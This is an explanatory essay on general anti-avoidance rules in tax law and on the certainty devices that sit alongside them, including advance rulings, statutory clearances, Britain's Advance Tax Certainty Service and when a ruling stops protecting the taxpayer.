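# Advance rulings, clearances and published examples as sources of certainty alongside anti-avoidance rules

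## Open-ended anti-avoidance rules and the uncertainty they create

A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) is a statutory rule that cancels tax advantages from arrangements that comply with the wording of the law but defeat its purpose. Britain, Canada, Australia and many other countries have one. A GAAR does not list the transactions it covers, so a taxpayer planning a deal cannot always tell from the text whether the rule will apply. Tax authorities have therefore developed ways to provide certainty in advance, including rulings on single transactions, statutory clearances, worked examples and risk ratings. These vary considerably in the assurance they provide, and most do not settle the purpose of the arrangement, which is the most important question under a GAAR. Businesses that build products on AI models face a similar problem, since a model may decline an instruction because of its apparent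 purpose even when no specific rule forbids it.

### Evasion, avoidance and planning

Tax evasion means breaking the law, usually by lying about the facts, as when a shopkeeper leaves cash sales out of the accounts. In tax avoidance, the reported facts are true, but the taxpayer claims that the law, read literally, taxes the arrangement lightly or not at all, an outcome the legislature never intended. Ordinary tax planning means choosing among options that the law openly offers, taking into account the tax due on each. *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), issued by the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), gives the example of a hairdresser opening a salon. She can trade alone, join a partnership, set up a company or work for someone else's company. Each option carries a different tax bill, and the guidance accepts that she may consider this when choosing.

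Dishonesty distinguishes evasion from avoidance and planning. The line between avoidance and planning depends on what a provision was meant to do, and people can disagree about that in good faith. Nielsen (2021), in *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, describes the American version of this line as clear in many instances but the source of a great deal of controversy. Terminology also varies. The British rule is called a general anti-*abuse* rule because it targets only the worst avoidance, and HMRC can still challenge milder schemes under other parts of the tax code.

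Detailed tax rules make avoidance easier because taxpayers can arrange their affairs to fall just inside or outside a precise limit. For many British tax purposes, a company belongs to a group if the parent owns at least 75% of it. HMRC mentions schemes in which a group temporarily transfers 26% of a subsidiary's shares to an outsider. The business carries on as before, but the subsidiary no longer meets the statutory definition of a group member, so any tax result that depended on membership changes.

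Other schemes combine several reliefs that are each harmless alone. HMRC describes one for second homes, which, unlike main homes, are normally subject to capital gains tax when the owner disposes of them at a profit. The owner put the house into a trust and claimed a relief that postponed the tax, so the trustees took over the house at its original cost. The trustees let a beneficiary live there as a main residence, then returned the house to the owner and claimed the exemption for main residences. The exemption covered the whole gain, including the part that had built up before the beneficiary moved in. The owner got the house back at its current market value, with no tax on the gain. Parliament stopped the scheme in 2003.

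When a legislature closes one gap in the tax rules, taxpayers often find another. An article in Tax Notes, an American tax periodical, gives an example involving the foreign tax credit, which lets American taxpayers set foreign tax against their tax at home. Companies had bought shares just before a dividend, collected the credit for the foreign tax withheld from it, and then sold the shares. Congress responded with section 901(k), which required them to hold the shares for a minimum period. Taxpayers moved on to similar deals with interest and royalties, so Congress passed section 901(l).

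Choi (2022), in *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, calls putting a statute's purpose above its text the obvious remedy for tax avoidance, but argues that this is not enough. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) writes that remedy into legislation.

### The parts of a general anti-avoidance rule

Most general anti-avoidance rules, including the British one in Part 5 of the *Finance Act 2013*, require a tax advantage, apply a test of purpose or abuse, and allow the tax to be recomputed.

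The requirement for a tax advantage is easy to meet, because the Act counts any relief, repayment, reduction or deferral of tax, and HMRC reads the list as open-ended. To identify an advantage, HMRC compares the taxpayer's position with what would most likely have happened without the abusive purpose, which may be no transaction at all.

The next test is whether obtaining a tax advantage was the purpose, or a main purpose, of an arrangement. The British test is objective. It depends on what an observer could reasonably conclude from the circumstances, so nobody has to prove what the taxpayer privately intended. HMRC calls the threshold deliberately low and says that moving a company's accounting date to benefit from transitional rules could meet it in the right context.

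The rule applies only to abusive arrangements, which keeps ordinary tax planning outside its scope. The Act lists contrived steps, the exploitation of shortcomings in the law, and results at odds with the law's policy as relevant factors. Under what practitioners call the double reasonableness test, an arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A judge who finds an arrangement unreasonable must therefore still treat it as not abusive if someone else could reasonably take the opposite view.

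If an arrangement fails that test, HMRC recomputes the tax on a "just and reasonable" basis. Where a real commercial deal underlies the arrangement, HMRC taxes the version of that deal that a taxpayer would most likely have carried out without the abusive features. It may not choose an alternative simply because it raises the most tax.

A targeted anti-avoidance rule applies to a single relief or regime, and is usually triggered by a purpose test. Many targeted rules have no second test like the one in the British general anti-abuse rule, so the outcome depends on whether saving tax was a main purpose. For companies doing everyday deals, targeted rules can be a greater worry than a general rule.

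### Rules, standards and the cost of not knowing

Legal theorists would call the 75% test a rule and the GAAR a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of how lawmakers should frame legal commands, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, before people act. A court or an official decides the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, when judging what somebody has already done. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter.

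Rules typically take more work to create than standards, because drafters have to think the cases through beforehand. Standards tend to take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for judges later. A rule is therefore worth drafting when the same situation recurs thousands of times, while a standard suits the unusual transaction that no drafter foresaw. Avoidance schemes tend to be unusual in this way, which is a large part of the case for a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR). Loutinsky (2012), in *Gladwellian Taxation*, a study of the Canadian rule, classes GAARs as broad, flexible standards that depend on judicial interpretation.

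British taxpayers cannot wait for that interpretation, because under self-assessment they work out their own liability and must apply the GAAR to their own affairs when they file. Someone who files as though a clearly abusive scheme had worked risks a penalty. HMRC suggests that taxpayers who are unsure declare their doubt in the blank space on the return, but doing so does not tell them whether the GAAR applies.

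Uncertainty about an open-ended anti-avoidance rule can deter lawful business, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a company can reorganise itself at a cost of £600,000, for a commercial gain of £300,000 and a tax relief of £500,000 that Parliament intended it to have. The company comes out £200,000 ahead. Because the reorganisation is worthwhile only with the relief, an observer could well say that tax was a main purpose, and the company then depends on the abuse filter for protection. Suppose also that its advisers see a 30% chance that the authority will cancel the relief and add a penalty of half its value. The expected loss is 30% of £750,000, or £225,000, so the company drops a plan that the law was written to encourage. The same penalty would not deter a promoter's scheme that costs £50,000 and would save £2 million in tax, even with a 60% chance of failure, because the expected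 saving is £800,000 and the expected penalty £600,000. An assurance costing £50,000 would have rescued the reorganisation, while the promoter would be unlikely to ask for one.

Those numbers were chosen to make the point, and a heavier penalty would defeat the scheme too. Baker and Raskolnikov make a more general argument in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. They model firms that care only about expected profit, and find that the harm from uncertainty depends on how the state enforces the law. Their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's blog on business law, says that uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger departures from the law are more likely to draw action. With vaguer law, a firm's position may turn out far safer than it needed to be, which earns the firm nothing, or it may fall short, which costs it money.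 Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clarity and will even accept less favourable rules if they are clear. Tax audits are plausibly targeted in this sense, though the model was not built for tax in particular.

It is harder to say how much lawful business a GAAR deters in practice. In Britain, the double reasonableness test should make the risk small for ordinary deals, but International Tax Review's *Insights on the latest UK GAAR Guidance* finds it paradoxical that a rule meant to be narrow has threshold tests that could describe conventional planning. HMRC also treats some common opinions as unreasonable, including the opinion that drafting mistakes are Parliament's problem and anyone may exploit them. An adviser therefore has to predict both what a judge will think of the deal and which opinions about it the judge will accept as reasonable.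 Nielsen reports that in the United States, judges who keep closely to statutory text have cut back anti-abuse doctrines because they worry that taxpayers can no longer rely on the law.

Some of the uncertainty is deliberate. HMRC describes the GAAR's main aim as deterrence, and the rule would deter promoters less if they knew exactly which arrangements it covered.

### The devices compared

A certainty device is any official means of telling taxpayers how a rule will be applied before they are assessed under it. In Kaplow's terms, it supplies some of a standard's content early. An advance ruling gives one taxpayer, on request, the tax authority's written statement of how the law applies to a described transaction. A statutory clearance is narrower and confirms, under a procedure laid down in legislation, that a named anti-avoidance rule will not apply to the transaction. Taxpayers need not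 apply for a safe harbour, because anyone who meets its conditions gets the stated treatment. An angel list names transactions to which an anti-avoidance doctrine will not be applied. The idea is best known from American arguments over the economic substance doctrine, which denies tax benefits to deals without real non-tax substance.

Some devices deal only with enforcement and do not settle how the law applies. Risk zones are colour-coded ratings of how likely the tax authority is to investigate an arrangement. A low-risk view is a statement by HMRC that it is unlikely to intervene under certain purpose tests. In cooperative compliance, a large company discloses its tax risks as they arise, and the authority responds early instead of auditing years later.

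Official guidance, with its worked examples, is addressed to everyone. In Britain it carries unusual weight because courts must take account of the parts approved by the GAAR Advisory Panel, a body independent of HMRC. The panel also gives opinions on cases in which HMRC wants to use the rule. HMRC publishes only the opinions it can anonymise, on its web page *Tax avoidance general anti-abuse rule* (2017). In July 2026 the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) considered a scheme that used dual payments for disguised remuneration, which is pay presented as something else, and concluded that entering into it was not a reasonable course of action. The opinion came too late for the people in that scheme, but it is a warning to anyone offered a similar one. Under the Finance Act, if an arrangement follows established practice that HMRC had accepted at the time, that counts as a sign that it is not abusive.

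| Device | Individual or general | Binding on the authority | Law or enforcement | Published or private | Able to settle purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance ruling | Individual | Usually, if the stated facts are complete and true | Law | Private, though some countries publish anonymised versions | Seldom; many authorities decline to rule on it |
| Statutory clearance | Individual | Yes, given full disclosure | Law | Private | Often, for the rule it names |
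| Guidance and worked examples | General | Not in itself; British courts must weigh the approved parts | Law | Published | No, but they show how the authority reasons |
| Advisory panel opinion | Individual, with lessons for similar cases | No | Law | Published if HMRC can anonymise it | No; it is an opinion on reasonableness, after the event |
| Accepted practice | General | No; it is evidence against abuse | Law | Usually published | No, though it may answer the charge of abuse |
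| Safe harbour | General | Yes, within its conditions | Law | Published | Usually makes the question unnecessary |
| Angel list | General | Depends on who issues it | Law | Published | Makes the question unnecessary for listed transactions |
| Risk zone or low-risk view | Either | Not on what the law means | Enforcement | Either | No |
| Cooperative compliance | Individual | Varies by country | Both | Private | Sometimes, as an informal view |

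Britain's GAAR has no clearance procedure of its own, but many other tax provisions do, and most of these require that avoiding tax not be a main purpose of the transaction. If HMRC had all the relevant information when it granted such a clearance, it cannot use the GAAR to override the clearance for that provision. It can still use the GAAR against other steps in a wider arrangement that the application left out.

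### Assurance as a map for avoiders

The standing objection to these assurances is that their precision helps avoiders. Once an authority has said exactly which transactions are safe, a promoter can design one that meets every stated condition and still produces a result nobody intended, much as the 26% share transfer relied on the exact limit of the group definition. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, raises a related concern. She expects that putting tax law into formal, machine-usable terms may make abusive shelters easier to develop and defend, even for people with little tax expertise. That is a forecast about formalised statutes, not a finding about rulings, but the concern applies to both because a more exactly described boundary makes it easier to design a transaction that falls just inside it.

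*When the IRS Prefers Not to*, an article on how the American tax authority regulates derivatives, concedes that clear lines almost always invite new planning, but still prefers them to a regime that leaves legitimate planners in doubt and often fails to act against flagrant abuse. If companies will take a worse rule in exchange for a clear one, as Baker and Raskolnikov's firms suggest, an authority can also limit the harm from such planning by drawing the safe area well inside what the law allows. A taxpayer who goes right up to that line has then still done nothing the authority minds. This works for transactions that the authority understood when it drew the line, but less well against combinations, like the second-home scheme, in which the law meant to allow each step on its own.

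The danger also depends on who can read the assurance. Every promoter in the country can read a published list, while a private ruling goes to only one taxpayer. However, a large advisory firm that applies for many clients, varying the facts a little each time, could work out roughly where the boundary lies.

Authorities usually guard against misuse of their assurances by attaching conditions. HMRC's treatment of accepted practice is typical. A taxpayer who follows the practice but adds a feature designed to gain a tax advantage may lose the protection, and HMRC may withdraw its acceptance for later arrangements. Such a condition makes it harder for promoters to use the published practice as a guide to designing schemes. But it also means that an honest applicant can rely on the assurance only if no part of the deal was included for tax reasons, which may be the question the applicant wanted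 answered.

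## How an advance ruling or a statutory clearance is obtained and whom it binds

An application for an advance ruling starts with the taxpayer's description of a planned transaction. Officials usually ask for more information before they reply, and the taxpayer can then go ahead and file a return based on the answer. A statutory clearance works in much the same way, except that Parliament sets the question and, usually, the time limit for answering it.

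### From the application to the tax return

Formal rulings are a fairly recent development. The IMF staff note *Should Taxpayers Be Able to Obtain Binding Advance Rulings?* (2004), which compares national practice, found that many countries had adopted them, most often under an express statutory power. Indonesia's tax authority instead worked from internal guidelines, so taxpayers could not be certain that its answers would bind it. Japan's tax authority issued no written private rulings.

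Suppose a food company is planning a £60 million cold store in a country that lets businesses deduct the cost of equipment quickly and the cost of buildings slowly or never. The store's insulated panels will cost £9 million and could be classed as either. The company's application sets out the facts, including how the panels are fixed, what they hold up and whether anyone could remove them. It then asks whether the £9 million is spending on equipment, which is narrow enough for an official to answer. A request to confirm the tax treatment of the whole project would probably fail.

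Every country in the IMF survey limited advance rulings to future transactions, though it can be hard to tell whether a transaction is still in the future once the parties have signed a binding contract or completed the first of several steps. Hungary also refused to rule on anything due to happen in the current tax year.

Officials might then ask the cold store company for engineering drawings, or for its answer to the argument that even a well-insulated wall is still a wall. They do not normally check the facts as an auditor would, because the ruling applies only to the store described in the application. If the company builds something different, it may have no protection.

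If the answer is favourable, the company builds the store, deducts the £9 million on its return and keeps the ruling on file. The authority can still examine the return and check whether the finished panels match the description and cost £9 million, but it can no longer argue that they are part of the building.

### Why the answer usually binds only the authority

The company in this example could also ignore an unfavourable ruling and claim the deduction. In most of the countries that IMF staff surveyed, a ruling binds the tax authority but not the taxpayer, who can file differently.

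A ruling binds the tax authority but not the taxpayer because legislation imposes the tax and the courts ultimately decide what the legislation means. An authority can promise to follow its own reading, since the promise restricts only its own conduct, but if it imposed that reading on a taxpayer it would be doing the work of a court. According to the IMF note, some countries were reluctant to allow private rulings at all because they feared that the authority would end up taxing people on the basis of its own decisions instead of the law.

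Making an adverse ruling binding on the applicant would also discourage applications. A company with an arguable but doubtful position would do better to file its return without asking and fight later, so the authority would hear mainly from taxpayers who were already safe. Mexico, at the time of the IMF survey, treated rulings as binding on both sides until the law changed, but either side could challenge a ruling in court.

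American and Australian rulings both bind only the tax authority, but the two systems treat a disappointed applicant very differently. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues private letter rulings under a procedure that it reissues each year. A letter ruling protects only the taxpayer who asked for it, and the tax code bars anyone else from citing it as precedent. Applicants generally cannot appeal against an adverse ruling. Officials who are leaning towards a refusal normally tell the applicant and offer a conference, after which the applicant can withdraw the request. Withdrawal avoids a written refusal, but the officials may still pass their view to the colleagues who audit the applicant's return. Requests commonly take six months or more, although the IRS has offered a fast track with a 12-week target for some corporate transactions.

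Under Schedule 1 to Australia's Taxation Administration Act 1953, a private ruling binds the Commissioner of Taxation once the taxpayer acts on it. A dissatisfied taxpayer can object to the ruling before being assessed and, if the objection fails, go to a tribunal or the Federal Court. An applicant who has had no answer after 60 days, not counting time spent waiting for information, can formally demand one, and can object if there is still no answer after 30 more days. The IMF note's description of Australian private rulings as having no legal force and no right of appeal relies on a guide last updated in 2001 and does not match the present law.

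An Australian company can therefore have a judge settle a point of law before it commits much money, if it can wait that long. An American company with an adverse ruling must either drop the plan or go ahead knowing that the IRS disagrees.

### Britain's Advance Tax Certainty Service

Britain's newest clearance procedure is closer to the American position. LexisNexis' *HMRC clearances* divides the British routes into statutory and non-statutory ones. The non-statutory service is for taxpayers who face material uncertainty about how the law applies to a particular transaction. The statutory routes include the older clearances for particular transactions and, since 1 July 2026, a service for very large investments. HMRC's *Advance Tax Certainty Service* describes the new service as offering a binding clearance on how the tax rules will apply to a major project, from before the final investment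 decision until the relevant return.

Investors wanted it because tax affects whether a large project can raise money. An article from the Association of Corporate Treasurers gives the examples of Heathrow's Terminal 2 and the £4.6 billion Thames Tideway Tunnel, a deep sewer under London. In both, the tax treatment affected cash flow, investors' returns and how much debt the project could carry.

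To use the service at launch, a project needed at least £1 billion of qualifying British spending over its lifetime. In *Advance tax certainty for major projects* (2025), the government's response to its consultation on the service, HM Treasury promised to review the threshold after twelve months and consider lowering it. The cut came after only four months. The law firm A&O Shearman reports in *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) that the threshold fell to £300 million on 4 November 2026, a week after the Budget of 28 October. Amdor, Brown and colleagues report the same reduction in *UK Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). By 19 November HMRC had put the new figure into its manual, including in an example of a case it would reject, in which a customer brings £300 million of cash into the country and starts buying back shares.

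That example reflects how HMRC counts spending. Spending on goods and services used in Britain qualifies, including machinery and software. Financing costs do not count, and neither do share purchases, because the government wants new assets, not changes in who owns existing ones. A company can still ask for a clearance about its financing once the project's other spending meets the threshold. At launch, HMRC accepted either a standalone project or a series of very similar ones with the same tax uncertainties, and it could take the projected cost of later phases into account when only the first had approval.

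An applicant starts by sending an expression of interest by email or through its Customer Compliance Manager, the HMRC official who handles a large company's affairs. A compulsory but informal early engagement meeting follows, where HMRC can point out that a question is outside the service before anyone has spent much on the application. HM Treasury cites these meetings as its reason for not creating a right of appeal against the rejection of an application. However, HMRC's manual mentions a right to a review where an application cannot progress to a clearance.

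The written application comes next. Besides a description of the deal, HMRC asks for the business plan or investment case that the company prepared for its own board or lenders, which shows what the company told people whose money was at stake. The applicant must also name the legislation it thinks applies and analyse the tax consequences. Where the law is open to more than one reading, it must summarise the alternatives and defend its own. It may enclose any professional advice it is happy to disclose. Finally, to meet HMRC's standard of "put all cards face upwards on the table", it declares that, to the best of its knowledge, HMRC has all the relevant facts and they are correct.

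To limit misuse of the service, HMRC requires a covering letter in which the company confirms that HMRC has not already considered the question, or declined to consider it, under another procedure. A company that dislikes the answer to a non-statutory application therefore cannot simply try again through this service. The company must also state in the letter how firmly it has committed itself, for instance whether its board has authorised the spending. HM Treasury says the service is not for testing alternative tax structures, and HMRC's clearances contain no advice on how to arrange a transaction.

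HMRC holds the scoping meeting only after it receives the application. Respondents to the consultation had suggested holding it earlier to save work, but HM Treasury refused, arguing that HMRC and the applicant can settle the plan only once they have the full disclosure. They agree a list of questions and a timetable, and may drop a question that could delay the rest. The clearance covers only what they have agreed. If HMRC notices other tax problems in the papers, it will raise them separately.

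The questions can concern corporation tax, VAT, stamp duty land tax, income tax, the payroll rules or the Construction Industry Scheme, under which contractors withhold tax from subcontractors. HMRC will not value assets, rule on legislation that Parliament has not yet passed, or clear the purpose tests in anti-avoidance rules. HM Treasury also excludes any area of law that is going through the courts, so an investor may be unable to get an answer to the question that matters most. A&O Shearman mentions the dispute over the tax treatment of predevelopment costs in *Orsted West of Duddon Sands v HMRC*, which the Supreme Court decided in HMRC's favour in 2026. A developer could not have used a service with this exclusion to settle the point while the appeal was pending.

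HMRC will not usually clear matters of fact either, though it considers them case by case. Deloitte's *Navigating HMRC’s new Advance Tax Certainty service* (2026), based on the draft guidance, calls this surprising. Its example is the question of when a project starts to trade, which can determine the tax treatment of spending before and after that point. The answer depends on applying a legal test to the project's circumstances, so law and fact are hard to separate. If HMRC read the exclusion broadly, it could decline to answer many of the questions that matter to investors.

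A named official leads the work on each application. According to Deloitte, a clearances approval board of HMRC policy, operational and legal staff then reviews the recommendation to keep decisions consistent. HMRC aims to issue a clearance within 90 days of the formal submission. HM Treasury describes this as an ambition for the average time taken, and each applicant agrees its own target. The 90 days exclude the expression of interest and the early meeting, so a company with a financing deadline has to start more than 90 days ahead.

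According to HMRC's manual, the finished document records the questions, whether HMRC agrees with the proposed treatment, the facts and assumptions behind its view, and the period covered. The first period can last up to five years. HM Treasury defends this limit on the grounds that the risk of the project or the law changing grows over time. Many respondents accepted five years if renewal was simple, but several warned that infrastructure and property projects run far longer. A clearance can be renewed, and Deloitte says applicants must ask for this at least six months before it expires.

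Large projects often use a company that does not exist yet, so the applicant for a clearance can be different from the company that benefits from it. HMRC's *Draft guidance for the Advance Tax Certainty Service* makes the clearance binding in relation to the entity that will spend the money, even if its future parent applied. If that entity is later sold, the clearance normally stays with it. If the entity sells the asset instead, the clearance does not pass to the buyer. Someone who wants to buy a power station and keep the tax treatment given in its clearance would therefore prefer to buy the company that owns it.

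### What happens when HMRC disagrees

Many respondents wanted a way to appeal when HMRC disagrees with the applicant about the law, and some suggested an independent panel. HM Treasury declined, arguing that a clearance is not a mutual agreement. The applicant can still file on its own view and can use the ordinary appeals if HMRC challenges the return. HMRC is bound on a point only if the applicant files in line with the clearance.

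The argument is sound on legal rights but weaker on timing. A developer that got an unfavourable answer in 2027, for a plant whose allowances would first appear on a return in 2031, would have nothing to take to a tribunal for four years. By then it would have built the plant or abandoned the project. Deloitte adds that a company filing contrary to HMRC's stated view should expect an enquiry into its return. By that stage the company will have given HMRC its business plan, its legal analysis and a summary of the competing readings. A lender would probably treat HMRC's adverse view as binding, even though it is not.

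A few respondents worried about how appeals would fit with commercial timetables, and an appeal on a difficult point could still be unresolved when the investment decision has to be made. Australia nevertheless allows appeals and lets applicants decide whether a hearing is worth the time.

### How sure HMRC must be

Deloitte also asked how confident HMRC must be before it clears a position, and found no answer in the draft guidance. Tax advisers grade a position as virtually certain to be correct, as one that "should" be correct (a high probability), or as more likely than not to be correct (above 50%). If HMRC clears only positions that are virtually certain to be correct, the service will mostly help people who hardly need it.

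Officials might be cautious about clearing a treatment when the law is uncertain. Suppose a treatment would save a developer £40 million in tax, and there is a 55% chance that a court would uphold it. By clearing it, HMRC gives up a 45% chance of collecting the £40 million, worth £18 million on average. If the chance of the court upholding it were 95%, HMRC would give up only £2 million on average. But the developer needs clearance more in the uncertain case, where it could decide whether the project goes ahead. At 95%, a good legal opinion might satisfy the banks.

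Under another reading of the standard, the approval board asks only which interpretation of the law HMRC thinks is right, and 55% could be enough. An adviser's grade forecasts what a court would do, whereas HM Treasury describes a clearance as a binding decision on the government's view of the law. HMRC has to take a view whenever it examines a return, even on points that a court might decide either way. But the board also checks that decisions fit HMRC's policy positions, so it may well hesitate over a close call that other taxpayers could hear about. Applicants will learn the real standard only slowly from the first decisions, because the government has decided not to publish clearances for now.

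### Statutory clearances for share deals and reconstructions

The service does not cover a transaction for which another statutory clearance exists. A group that reorganises its shareholdings before building a power station must therefore apply separately for clearance of the reorganisation. That application follows an older procedure, which settles whether avoiding tax was a main purpose, a question the new service does not cover.

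In a share exchange, one company buys another and pays with its own new shares. The sellers make a gain on paper but receive no cash to pay tax on it. The Taxation of Chargeable Gains Act 1992 therefore treats the new shares as if they were the old ones, so the sellers are not taxed until they dispose of them. Similar relief applies to company reconstructions, where a business moves to a different company under broadly the same owners. An anti-avoidance rule withdraws the relief if the parties aimed to avoid tax. Under sections 138 and 139 of the Act, a company involved can ask HMRC beforehand to confirm that this rule will not apply.

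Under the Act, HMRC has 30 days from receiving the application to decide or to ask for more particulars. The company normally has 30 days to supply them, and the 30 days for a decision then start again. If there is one round of questions and each side uses all its time, the decision is due after about 90 days, the same as the average time hoped for under the new service. If HMRC refuses or misses the deadline, the company has 30 days to require it to send the application to a tribunal. A favourable tribunal decision has the same effect as a clearance from HMRC.

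A separate clearance is available under the rules on transactions in securities. An owner who takes profits out of a company as a dividend pays income tax on them, so she might instead sell the company to another company she controls and take the same money as the price of her shares, hoping to pay capital gains tax at a lower rate. HMRC can counteract such deals if obtaining the tax advantage was a main purpose. The Income Tax Act 2007 lets the taxpayer apply for clearance before or after the deal, and the Corporation Tax Act 2010 has a matching procedure for companies. HMRC again has 30 days. Here, though, a taxpayer who is refused clearance can appeal to a tribunal only after HMRC acts against the transaction.

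HM Treasury left purpose tests out of the new service because of "the level of investigation required to form a final view of purpose". Under the older provisions, HMRC forms a view in 30 days, probably because it is applying a single rule to a familiar kind of deal. Applicants also do much of the investigating themselves. According to an article on Mondaq, a website that carries notes by law firms, HMRC expects a full account of the transaction, the parties and the commercial reasons, and incomplete disclosure may invalidate the clearance.

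### The 2026 changes to share exchange and reconstruction clearances

The government announced a reform of the share exchange and reconstruction rules in the November 2025 Budget. Ross Martin's *Finance Act 2026 receives Royal Assent* lists the reform among the contents of that Act, which became law on 18 March 2026.

Before the reform, the parties to a deal needed genuine (*bona fide*) commercial reasons, and the deal could not form part of arrangements with a main purpose of avoiding tax. The Act removes the first test and keeps the second. Under the new wording, the lack of a commercial reason should not by itself count against two sisters who want to divide a family company because they have fallen out. The Mondaq article nevertheless predicts that HMRC will look harder at commercial reasons. That is plausible, because a company that wants to show that tax was not a main purpose will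 have to show what the purpose was, and a business reason documented at the time is the easiest kind to prove.

The Act also ends an exemption for small shareholders. The anti-avoidance rule generally did not apply to people who held 5% or less of a company, on the sensible assumption that they had little say in how the buyer structured the deal. It can now apply to a manager with 3% of the shares.

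The last change concerns what HMRC may do when a deal fails the test. Under the old rule, the taxpayer lost the relief on the whole gain. HMRC now has a power of "just and reasonable" counteraction, which lets it cancel only the tax advantage it has identified. If a founder exchanged shares for £9 million of the buyer's shares and £1 million of loan notes, and chose the notes only to escape tax later, HMRC could tax the gain on the notes and leave the rest alone. That is fairer than taxing the whole gain at once, but according to the Mondaq article it also makes the outcome harder to predict. HMRC may also be more willing to pursue smaller tax motives now that it can do so without denying all relief on an otherwise ordinary sale.

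The new power fits awkwardly with the clearance procedure. *Autumn Budget 2025*, a briefing also published on Mondaq, notes that the government wanted to counteract one taxpayer's advantage without affecting the other parties, and finds it difficult to see how this could be reconciled with clearances that the companies obtain. A company applying under section 138 can explain why it is making the deal, but it may know nothing about the private tax plans of a manager with a 3% shareholding. If the company's clearance protects her, HMRC has given up a tax charge without examining her motives. If it does not, the company can no longer assure its shareholders that the exchange is safe for all of them.

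The briefing describes a transitional rule for deals already under way. HMRC would judge applications made before Budget day under the old law, provided the company issued the new shares or debentures within 60 days of the announcement or of the clearance decision, whichever was later.

A&O Shearman reports that the government will go ahead with a "more principles-based anti-avoidance framework" for transactions in securities and will consult on draft legislation in 2027. A broader principle would leave more owners of family companies unsure whether the rules apply when they sell, which would give them more reason to ask for clearance. At present, they cannot appeal to a tribunal if HMRC refuses it.

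## When a ruling stops protecting the taxpayer

A taxpayer can lose the protection of a ruling because the application left out a relevant fact or misstated one, because the taxpayer did something other than what the application described, or because the law or the authority's view of it changed. Losing the ruling does not in itself create a tax bill. The authority can then examine the transaction on its merits, and may still agree with the taxpayer. But the taxpayer no longer has the certainty it applied for, and by then it has usually spent the money on the transaction.

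Lawyers call the facts on which a ruling depends its material facts, or controlling facts in the United States. HMRC also writes "critical assumptions" into its clearances, and these assumptions can concern future events.

### Facts left out of the application

When HMRC gives an assurance without a specific statute behind it, the taxpayer has to rely on the English public law doctrine of legitimate expectation. Under this doctrine, a court can hold a public body to a promise if breaking it would be unfair enough to amount to an abuse of power. Since a 1999 Court of Appeal decision, judges in some cases decide for themselves whether the public interest justifies breaking the promise, instead of asking only whether the body acted irrationally.

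The leading tax case is *ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1990). Underwriting agents at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had invested in index-linked bonds. From exchanges with the Inland Revenue (HMRC's predecessor), they believed that the indexation gain would be taxed as capital. The Revenue decided to tax it as income, and the agents lost their challenge.

Lord Justice Bingham explained that a taxpayer who wants to rely on an official's answer must give full details of the specific transaction, identify the ruling it wants and make plain that it wants a fully considered one. The taxpayer should also explain how it intends to use the answer, because officials who knew that the reply would circulate throughout a market might refer the question to someone more senior or decline to answer. HMRC's phrase about putting all cards face upwards on the table comes from his judgment.

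The official's statement must also be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". An official who agrees with a taxpayer's reading of one section has not promised to drop every other argument for taxing the deal. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied this standard to a published booklet on tax residence, and most of the judges found that it did not contain the clear promise the taxpayers claimed.

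In *Matrix Securities* (1994), the Revenue withdrew a clearance it had given to the sponsor of an investment scheme. Investors would buy buildings in an enterprise zone, where the tax rules allowed generous deductions for the cost of commercial property. The sponsor's solicitors had described the scheme to a local tax inspector, who agreed with their analysis. The House of Lords upheld the withdrawal because the solicitors' letter had not fairly disclosed the scheme's finances, including how far the price exceeded the buildings' real value. The sponsor also knew that the Revenue wanted such requests to go to a specialist office, and a taxpayer cannot safely rely on an official it knows is the wrong person to ask.

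Under both cases, a taxpayer can lose protection without having been dishonest. An applicant may honestly leave out a fact because it is irrelevant on their own reading of the law, although it would matter on HMRC's. The Advance Tax Certainty Service reduces this risk by requiring applicants to summarise the competing interpretations, so they can see which facts the other side's argument depends on.

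Under section 138 of the Taxation of Chargeable Gains Act 1992, an older share exchange clearance is void unless the application fully and accurately disclosed "all facts and considerations material for the decision". HMRC does not have to revoke the clearance or show that anyone meant to mislead.

### Facts stated wrongly

A false statement is usually easier to prove than an omission because officials can check a specific sentence in the application. Under the Advance Tax Certainty Service, HMRC may revoke a clearance if it finds that it received false or misleading information. Because the applicant vouches for the facts only to the best of its knowledge, a company that makes an honest mistake might avoid a penalty but still lose its clearance. Deloitte reports that penalties range from £5,000 to £10,000 for failures that include careless or deliberate false statements, and that HMRC may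 treat a revoked clearance as if it had never been given.

In India, a separate body, the Board for Advance Rulings, decides whether to void a ruling. The Income Tax Department's *Advance ruling to be void in certain circumstances* (2026) sets out section 386 of the Income-tax Act 2025, which allows the Board to declare a ruling void from the start if it finds that the applicant obtained it by fraud or misrepresentation. A tax commissioner can ask the Board to make that finding. In Britain, HMRC itself decides whether to revoke a clearance it has given and from what date.

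### A transaction that differs from the description

Australia's private rulings apply to a specified scheme. If the taxpayer's circumstances differ materially from the facts in the ruling, the taxpayer cannot rely on it. In practice, a difference is material if it could change the answer. When American examiners audit a return, they similarly check that the ruling rests on an accurate account of the controlling facts and that the taxpayer carried out the transaction substantially as proposed.

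Britain's new service adds a duty to report changes. While HMRC is considering an application, the applicant must tell it as soon as possible about any change that could affect the tax position. After HMRC issues the clearance, the company must report material changes and review every year whether it still meets the conditions. HMRC can ask for the results of that review, and may revoke the clearance if the company does not supply information it requests.

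During the consultation, companies asked for a definition of "material" and argued that small changes in timing or cost should not reopen a clearance. HM Treasury replied that each clearance would set out its key facts and assumptions, and that guidance would indicate, though not exhaustively, which changes to report. It left the customer responsible for raising any change that might affect the clearance.

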